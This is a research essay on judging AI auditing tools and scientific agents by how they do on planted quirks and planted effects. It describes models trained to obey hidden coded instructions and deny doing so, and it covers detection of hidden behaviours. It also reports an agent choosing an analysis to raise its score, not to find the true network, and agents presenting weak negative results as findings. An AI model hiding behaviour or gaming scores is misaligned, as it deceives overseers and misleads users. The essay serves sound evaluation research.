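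The method works because the damage fades faster than the quirk. In one model with the age bias, the trigger rate was 72% without merging and slightly higher for the first merges, down to a *q* of 0.8. It fell below the required level only at a *q* of 0.6 or lower. Over the range of merges, accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's, and the naturalness score for reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1. For each of the three biases, merged models had the best combined validation score of any method.

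The design of that comparison favours merging, because models score higher on every validation measure the more they resemble the original model, and merging moves the weights towards it. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of realism, because a model that developed a fault during months of ordinary training would differ from its earlier self in many other ways, including style and ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers could optimise for the measures without making the models more realistic.

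The integrated version in the Lottery study allows a fairer comparison. Its natural counterpart is a model that went through the same stage of training with the unaltered data, so any difference between the two comes from the quirk data or chance. Designers can make this comparison only when the original training data are public and they can afford to run that stage twice.

### Leaks and broken habits

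Other alignment researchers, who published informal tests online in 2026, describe released model organisms as "fried". Most of the organisms they tested still did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but followed instructions less well than their original models and were less consistent in which outcomes they preferred. A designer who checked only general knowledge would have missed both problems.

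The same researchers found that some organisms repeat their training data unprompted. They collected 18,584 replies from AuditBench models built on Qwen 14B and trained on documents, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. About 15% of the replies still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% had no connection to the question, and about half of those also stated the hidden quirk as fact. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had hardly used the Qwen versions and that its main results came from Llama. In the tests, a Qwen model had also stopped reasoning before answering, which the developer attributed to a training format that left the reasoning out.

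If a model leaks memorised text, a tool can find the quirk by looking for that text. One such tool has the model continue many openings, then ranks the continuations by how much more probable each is under that model than under a trusted reference model. In a comment on the informal tests, the tool's developers claimed an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, compared with 58% for the best tool in the published results. They had not yet published the supporting data, and the two rates may come from different investigators, so the 73% figure is best treated as an unverified claim.

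Planted quirks can also be fragile. In another informal experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in coded text and to deny having done so. It obeyed in 81% of cases and admitted it in fewer than 1%. The researchers then applied a published method for making models more honest, which fine-tunes them to admit factual mistakes. Admissions rose to 59%, but the training removed most of the planted behaviour, and the model now obeyed the hidden instructions in only 8% of cases. The training also taught the model to confess regardless of what it had done, and it did so in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

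Training on 500 examples of ordinary instructions had almost the same effect as the honesty training, so the loss of the quirk was not specific to honesty training. A false belief planted in another model lasted longer, but ordinary fine-tuning still cut the rate at which the model expressed it from 77% to 29%. So when an audit includes fine-tuning, the designer has to measure the quirk again afterwards and count a confession only if the quirk is still there.

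Some fine-tuning audits do not depend on the quirk surviving intact. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, but update only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up sooner than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, most clearly when it updated 10% to 20% of the weights.

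They also tried it on behaviour nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts on which Qwen3.6-35B claims to have run code that it cannot run, but none on which it lashes out at users or recommends hard drugs. With 5% of its weights adjustable, the model reached 64% of the level of fabricated code runs it reached with all its weights adjustable. The figure was zero for the other two behaviours. In this respect, the natural behaviour responded much like a planted one.

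Developers train chatbots to avoid insults and drug advice in particular, so any model might learn those behaviours more slowly, which weakens the comparison. A second test avoids this problem by comparing different models on one behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and it needed fewer adjustable weights to learn to do so openly than two other models that lack the tendency. Still, Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit, and an auditor has to suspect the right behaviour before using the method.

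### Whether imperfect plants can still rank tools

Researchers who use model organisms can accept most of these criticisms and still defend the practice. They need to know which tools are better, not a tool's exact success rate on natural faults. If traces and damage affect every tool about equally, or if the effects cancel out over many ways of planting, the ranking could be right even though the scores are wrong. Szablewski and colleagues similarly recommend testing tools on organisms built in many different ways and treating no single result as meaningful.

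The Lottery study cannot show whether this works, because it ranks training methods, not tools. Its four detection methods use different scales, such as the share of correct answers and the probability of relevant tokens, so their scores cannot be compared directly. But the study shows that the effect of a planting method depends on the tool, which undermines the assumption that the errors are shared.

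AuditBench provides a more direct test because it measures every tool's success in the same way. Most of its best tool's lead came from the document-trained models, and the tool hardly helped on the KTO versions of the conversation-trained models. The overall winner therefore depends on how many models of each kind the benchmark contains.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose tool A finds the quirk in 80% of document-trained models and 30% of conversation-trained ones, while tool B finds it in 50% and 40%. If *w* is the share of document-trained models, A has the higher average when:

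80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) > 50*w* + 40(1 − *w*)

This holds whenever *w* is above 0.25. A benchmark with equal numbers of document-trained and conversation-trained models would rank A first, by 55% to 45%. But if natural faults are more like those in the conversation-trained models, B is the better tool, and adding more document-trained models would only make the incorrect ranking look more certain.

Averaging over several methods also requires more models than most benchmarks have. Suppose the gap between two tools has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across planting methods. With seven methods, the average gap has a standard error of 25/√7 = 9.4 points and must reach about 23 points to be statistically significant. With 28 methods, about 10 points would be enough.

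The defence is therefore sound when one tool beats another on every kind of organism, including integrated and distilled ones. That result would not depend on the mix of organisms, although natural faults could still be unlike any of them. When the tools' ranking changes from one kind to another, an average hides the most useful information, so researchers should publish the results for each kind separately.

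### What to publish with a planted model

Most of the problems above are easy to check for. The measurements in this checklist would let other researchers judge how informative a detection result on a planted model is.

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the quirk | Trigger and counterfactual rates on new prompts, for the planted and original models | A weak quirk, or one that appears everywhere |
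| Visibility from outside | Give ordinary replies to an investigator that does not know the quirk | A quirk that needs no special tool |
| Traces in the activations | Decode the average difference on unrelated text and count the relevant tokens | A constant shift towards the subject of the training data |
| Leakage | Count unrelated replies that mention names or facts from the training data | Memorised text that gives the quirk away |
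| Abilities | Compare general knowledge, knowledge of the field, conversation and instruction-following with the original model | Damage that could help or hinder a tool |
| Style of reasoning | Test whether a judge can tell the two models' solutions apart | Habits copied from the training data |
| Durability | Measure the quirk again after 500 examples of ordinary fine-tuning, and after any audit that changes the weights | An audit that erases what it is meant to find |
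| False matches | Grade the tool's output against the keys for other quirks | Apparent detections that are due to chance |
| Dependence on the method | Plant the same quirk in several ways at equal strength, and give each result separately | A ranking of tools that holds for only one kind of organism |
| Training record | Publish the data, their source and proportions, the number of examples and the learning rate | Differences between models that seem to have the same quirk |

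## Testing whether success carries over to real discovery

Success on planted effects could carry over to real research in two ways. Scores on planted tasks might predict which agents will do well at real research, and training on these tasks might make an agent better at it. Either claim can be true without the other, so they need different experiments. For example, a vocabulary test may predict how well students read, but teaching them the words on the test may not make them better readers.

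### Training on planted tasks

Lorup tested the training claim on a language model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In a method called self-training, the model attempted many problems, a program kept the successful attempts, and the model learned to imitate them. Later rounds also included some successful attempts by larger models. On new problems from 12 of the families the model had practised, its success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%.

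On three families that Lorup kept out of training, the model's score rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. Each of these closely resembles a family the model had practised. For example, the counterfeit-coin puzzle is similar to finding one contaminated sample with a few group tests. Two of the three families improved and the third stayed at zero. This is too little evidence to conclude that the model learned a general skill. In the simulated physics families, the model solved about 1% of problems before and after training, even in the families it had practised.

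Part of the gain came from following the rules of the interface more often. The share of attempts that ended without a legal action fell from 9.0% to 1.6%. The largest improvement was in the contaminated-sample problems, where the untrained model had ended 59% of its attempts without a legal action. Excluding that family, the gain on practised families was 3.4 percentage points. Self-training also helps little where a model never succeeds, because the model has no successful attempts of its own to imitate.

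Reinforcement learning can also use failures. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Lorup applied it to the replication tasks, in which the agent checks a laboratory claim and plans a repeat of the experiment. After training on 384 of these tasks, the model's success rate on 30 new ones rose from 22.1% to 72.1%.

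This skill did not carry over to a neighbouring family of tasks, in which the agent decides whether two laboratory methods are interchangeable. Success on these tasks went from 14.1% to 12.5%. When Lorup replaced a third of the replication tasks with tasks from this family, success on the family reached 32.8%.

On a broader benchmark of laboratory data analysis, the model trained only on replication improved from 0.501 to 0.605. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a larger token allowance, scored 0.849. The trained model had learned to finish more reliably, but not to analyse the data better. It gave a usable answer to 97.6% of the problems, up from 81.3%, but its accuracy on the 505 problems it answered both before and after training was almost unchanged (0.645 before and 0.642 after).

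Lorup also tried the model on 38 workflows built from three published cancer-biology experiments. The final version scored 0.454, compared with 0.447 before training. A version saved earlier in the same run scored 0.586, although it did slightly worse on the planted replication tasks. Choosing by planted score would therefore have selected the version that did worse on real data. With only three source experiments, the difference could be due to chance. Lorup has reserved a larger real-data test for the main comparison and has not yet looked at the results.

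### From simulated to published data

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that synthetic training helps with real data. Its agent receives a scientific question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, runs it and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

The 8,642 training tasks are simulated studies. A language model writes code that generates data with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one, and some datasets also contain missing or extreme values. The code then runs a suitable test on the data and uses the result as the answer key, so the key can differ from the planted effect. In about one in 20 datasets without an effect, a correct test will still give a significant result at the 5% level, and the agent earns its reward by reporting an effect. This is reasonable for teaching statistics, but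 it doesn't score the agent on whether it found the truth.

The test set, P-Bench, has 425 tasks that use data from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. Under the strict score, an answer counts only if it has the right conclusion and a p-value close to the one from the reference analysis. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's strict score from 36.3% to 65.7% on the easier tasks and from 13.2% to 30.6% on the harder ones. This matched GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, which scored 64.7% and 30.5%. Memory of the published papers is unlikely to explain the gain, because the model had the same memory before training.

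Miao and colleagues compared the meaning of the prompts to check how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. The test prompts resembled the training prompts less than the training prompts resembled one another, so the test contains no near copies. But this comparison covers only the prompts. In both sets, the agent receives the hypothesis, works in the same software and decides at the same significance level, and the designers added flaws to some of the data.

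As in Lorup's study, much of the gain came from completing more runs. In one run on each of the 425 tasks, successes rose from 124 to 212, while operational failures fell from 185 to 36. Among runs without such a failure, the success rate rose only from 51.7% to 54.5%. This comparison understates the trained model's improvement a little, because the tasks it had newly learned to complete were probably harder. Errors in choosing a method also fell from 50 to 29, even though many more runs got far enough for one to occur, so the model's statistical judgement probably improved too.

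The table arranges the tests in each study from closest to furthest from the training tasks.

| Training | Test | Distance from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorup, self-training | 12 practised families | New problems from the same generators | 0.090 | 0.148 |
| Lorup, self-training | Three unpractised families | Related puzzles, same interface | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Lorup, reinforcement learning | 30 replication tasks | New problems from the same generator | 0.221 | 0.721 |
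| Lorup, reinforcement learning | Eight method-comparison tasks | A different laboratory decision | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Lorup, reinforcement learning | 632 laboratory analysis problems | A wider range of questions, same statistics software | 0.501 | 0.605 |
| Lorup, reinforcement learning | 38 published-data workflows | Real data, related questions | 0.447 | 0.454 |
| Miao and colleagues | 203 easier P-Bench tasks | Real data, same kind of question | 0.363 | 0.657 |
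| Miao and colleagues | 222 harder P-Bench tasks | Real data, with harder methods or added flaws | 0.132 | 0.306 |

Success may carry over more easily from simulated to real data than from one kind of question to another. Miao and colleagues changed the source of the data but kept the kind of question, and most of the benefit remained. The benefit disappeared on Lorup's method-comparison tasks, which are as artificial as the replication tasks but involve a different question. The published-data workflows fit this explanation less well, because their questions resemble those in the replication tasks, yet the final score hardly changed.

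Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, build training tasks from real datasets without planting effects. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and a program runs a reference analysis and stores its steps in a hidden graph. If the analysis has *N* required steps, the agent earns 1/(*N* + 1) for each step it completes and the same for a valid final submission. They report that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the best results on benchmarks of hypothesis-driven data analysis. The method keeps the irregularities of real data, but it gives no credit for a sound analysis that uses different steps. Training the same model separately on each kind of task, with equal computing time, would show whether planting effects has any advantage beyond convenience.

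### Do planted scores predict real ones?

Testing whether success on planted tasks predicts success on real ones requires scoring the same agents on both. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) is one of the few studies to do this. It has 264 tasks from published research and 903 synthetic ones. For the synthetic tasks, a language model generates a hypothesis and the formulas that connect the variables, and a program then produces data with noise and missing values. The researchers combined three language models with four ways of organising an agent, then had another model grade each answer from 0 to 100.

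They describe the scores on the two sets as similar and take this as a sign that the synthetic tasks capture the complexity of real ones. But similar averages do not mean that the same agents do well on both. Across the 12 combinations, the published scores on the two sets have a correlation of 0.63, but three of these agents received their grade after each attempt and could try again, which raised their scores on both sets. Among the other nine, the correlation is −0.29, with a 95% interval from about −0.80 to 0.46. This interval is too narrow, because the nine agents share three models and are not independent. Averaged over those nine, Llama 3 did worst of the three models on the real tasks and best on the synthetic ones.

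The real tasks were also an imperfect standard. Llama 3 scored 11.5 on them by guessing from the description without seeing the data, the same as it scored with one of the data-analysis methods. *GenoMAS* (2025) later examined 20 of the biology tasks and found that an agent could score about 70 on nine of them by echoing the question, but only about 1.5 on the other 11. Even when the judge in that test compared the correct answer with itself, it gave only 85 points out of 100. If agents can guess the answers to many of the real tasks, a low correlation may reflect a fault in those tasks as much as in the planted ones.

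The agents in *DiscoveryBench* are also far behind current ones. The best scored about 25, and *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites 33.7 as the best reported since.

For newer models, the only evidence is a comparison across separate benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the simulated worlds of *Unsatz*, but on the real research problems of *EurekaBench* the two tied on prediction and Claude Fable 5.1 scored much higher on insight. Choosing between them by their *Unsatz* scores would have meant picking the model that scored lower on insight, though two models tested in different settings cannot establish a pattern.

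### From invented rules to a laboratory

The Broad Institute's *Science sandboxes for AI scientists* could eventually provide better evidence. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, offers four environments in which agents choose experiments, and the results come from three kinds of source:

- In GRNBox and CodonBox, they come from rules that the designers invented. The institute calls this a "dry" source.
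- In MPRAbox, where agents design a library of 50,000 DNA sequences, the source is "damp", meaning a model trained on experimental data that approximates what an experiment would show.
- In MelanomaBox, the source is "wet". An automated laboratory applies the drug combination an agent proposes to melanoma cells and measures how many survive.

Because one agent can enter all four, researchers could compare its results on planted rules with its results in a physical experiment. However, the four differ in their tasks as well as in where their results come from. An agent might be good at working out the structure of a network and poor at choosing drugs, whether or not the results are real. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the source of the results, for example by having agents propose drug combinations to an invented simulator, a trained model and the laboratory in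 turn.

The organisers say in the Broad Institute's *About BroadBox* that they want to measure whether an agent discovered the rule or only exploited a shortcut. The Broad Institute has posted a report by Claude Opus 5 which shows that this distinction can be hard to draw. The agent investigated three simulated regulatory networks, one with 64 variables, of which it could set only 17. It concluded that each variable directly affects only a few others. But it then chose a statistical method that assigns some effect to almost every pair, because its own simulation of the scoring suggested that a variable listed with no effects would receive no credit. This may have been the best choice for the score, but it would not help a biologist who wanted to know which links exist. The report is the agent's own account, not a graded result, and the organisers list their paper as forthcoming.

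### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a task much closer to ordinary research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and full web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

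The agents did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers rejected the results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects and failed in similar ways.

The agents' early ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents ruled them out using small datasets they had put together by hand or generated, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers assess their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

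Few planted tasks would expose these failures, because the task designers supply the data, state the question and decide what counts as an answer. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew an agent had written the papers. Stronger models have also appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues did not score the same agents on planted tasks, so their results show what such tasks may miss, but not how well scores on them predict success at real discovery.

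### Planted bugs in software

Software testing has faced the same problem for longer. Since the 1970s, researchers have made small changes to working programs, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counted how many a set of tests catches. LAVA, a system from 2016, automatically plants security bugs in real programs and records an input that triggers each one.

Comparisons of planted and natural software bugs have given mixed results. Automated tools have tended to find planted bugs more easily than natural ones. Test suites that catch more planted changes tend to catch more real bugs, but larger suites catch more of both, and the relationship weakens among suites of equal size. Similarly, a more capable AI model may do better on both planted and real tasks, so a correlation between the two could reflect general ability rather than a specific ability to make discoveries.

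Checking whether success on planted cases carries over to real ones is harder in research than in software. Programmers keep records of real bugs and their fixes, so researchers can rerun an old version of a program and see whether a test catches the bug. A research claim has no such record until people have verified it. Real discovery also includes decisions that a planted task doesn't require, whereas natural and planted bugs are the same kind of thing.

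Tools that audit language models could be tested on faults found in past models, much as programmers use old bugs. Kane and colleagues took a step in this direction by trying their fine-tuning method on behaviours that nobody had planted. On a model in current use, an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the tool failed or the model has no fault. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping versions whose faults became known later. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. An auditor unaware of this history could investigate that version and an earlier one, and the developer would know which had the fault.

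### Designing a prediction study

The simplest study gives a group of agents both planted and real tasks and calculates the correlation *r* between their scores. Its precision depends mainly on the number of agents, *n*. The usual method converts *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), with standard error 1/√(*n* − 3)

With ten agents and an observed correlation of 0.6, *z* is 0.69 and its standard error is 1/√7 = 0.38. The 95% interval for *z* is −0.05 to 1.43. This converts back to a correlation between −0.05 and 0.89, so planted scores could be either useless or excellent predictors of real discovery.

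| Number of agents | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Ten agents is a realistic number for current studies. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and Zuo, 2026) compared ten agents on 90 tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. Adding agents is easy if they can share a language model, but thirty agents built on five models provide much less information than thirty that each use a different model.

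Using too few real tasks would also make the correlation between planted and real scores look weaker than it is. Suppose agents' true success rates on real research have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each agent attempts 20 tasks, chance adds a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/20) = 11 points to its score. True differences between agents then account for 10²/(10² + 11²), or about 45%, of the variance in real scores. Even if the planted scores contain no error, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.8 × √0.45 = 0.54. With 100 real tasks per agent, it would appear as 0.72.

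Real tasks take a lot of work to build. *DiscoveryBench* spent up to 90 hours per dataset trying to reproduce published analyses, and about 30% of these attempts failed. It also searched 785 research records for usable code and ended up with three. A new study could save effort by reusing the 40 tasks in *TruthInsightBench* or the 90 in *NatureBench*, although agents may have seen the source papers.

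The researchers should decide how to grade the real tasks before seeing any results. *Before the Action* (2026) had 15 language models propose hypotheses for 988 cases. The models' ranking changed depending on whether judges compared answers in pairs or scored each answer against a rubric. Researchers who chose the grading method afterwards could pick the one that agreed best with the planted scores.

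The study also needs a measure of general ability, such as a standard coding benchmark. If planted scores have a correlation of 0.6 with real ones, 0.8 with general ability, and real scores have a correlation of 0.7 with general ability, the correlation that remains after accounting for general ability is:

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7)/√((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.04/0.43 ≈ 0.09

In this case, the planted tasks would add almost nothing to what the coding benchmark had already shown.

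### Pairing planted and real tasks

Pairing planted and real tasks can explain why an agent succeeds on the planted ones and fails on the real ones, which correlation cannot do. For each published finding, the designer builds a planted counterpart with the same question, tools, budget, grader and effect size, so that only the origin of the effect differs.

The method in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) would suit this purpose. Its benchmark keeps real data's variable names and each variable's distribution, but replaces the relationships between variables with planted ones. It contains 351 planted mechanisms, in datasets with 53 to 65 visible variables and at least a million cases. Some variables are decoys that correlate with the true causes but have no direct effect on the outcome.

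A designer could also use recorded measurements. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), agents operate a virtual instrument whose readings are interpolated from real experimental data. The task can then keep the noise and faults of the original equipment, but the agent can explore only the range of the measurements.

Suppose an agent solves 24 of 40 planted tasks and 16 of their 40 real counterparts. In 12 pairs it solves only the planted task, and in 4 only the real one. Its success rate is 20 percentage points lower on the real tasks, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 39 points. Pairing could show which kinds of planted task overstate ability, though it does not replace a larger group of agents. If the gap appeared only in pairs with messy data, for instance, designers would know what to make more realistic.

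### Designing a training study

To test the training claim, the researchers would need to train several copies of one model for the same length of time. One group of copies would practise on planted tasks and another on real datasets. A third would practise on planted tasks but earn a reward for any complete answer in the right format, correct or not. Comparing the first group with the third would separate gains due to better reasoning from gains due to completing answers more reliably. More reliable completion accounts for much of the gain in the studies by Lorup and by Miao and colleagues.

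Each group needs several training runs. If scores on real tasks have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs, the rule *n* ≈ 16σ²/Δ² gives 11 runs per group for detecting a gain of 10 points. Lorup's reinforcement learning took about nine hours per run on one GPU. At that rate, three groups of 11 runs would take about 300 GPU-hours, which many university labs could provide.

### Choosing what to investigate

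Neither study would measure an agent's ability to choose a question worth asking. Designers of planted tasks make that choice when they decide which effect to plant. They can plant several effects and check whether the agent reports the largest, but the largest effect in a dataset may be well known already or useless.

Many real tasks also don't require the agent to find the problem or decide how to measure progress on it. In *NatureBench*, the agent receives a scientific problem and tries to match the published result, which tests an important part of research. The strongest agent matched that result on 47.8% of tasks and clearly beat it on 17.8%. Agents mostly succeeded by turning the problem into a familiar kind of prediction task, and 45.1% of failures came from choosing the wrong method.

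*Before the Action* comes closer. It starts with a finished expert document, removes the conclusion and the evidence for it, and asks a model which hypotheses are worth considering. The expert's own hypothesis serves as the reference, so a better idea that the expert missed may get little credit. To avoid this, researchers could give agents a dataset and a budget but no question. Experts would rank the proposals before anyone has results, without knowing which came from agents, and the agents would then investigate a random sample. The sample should include some low-ranked proposals, because experts can also be wrong about which questions will matter.
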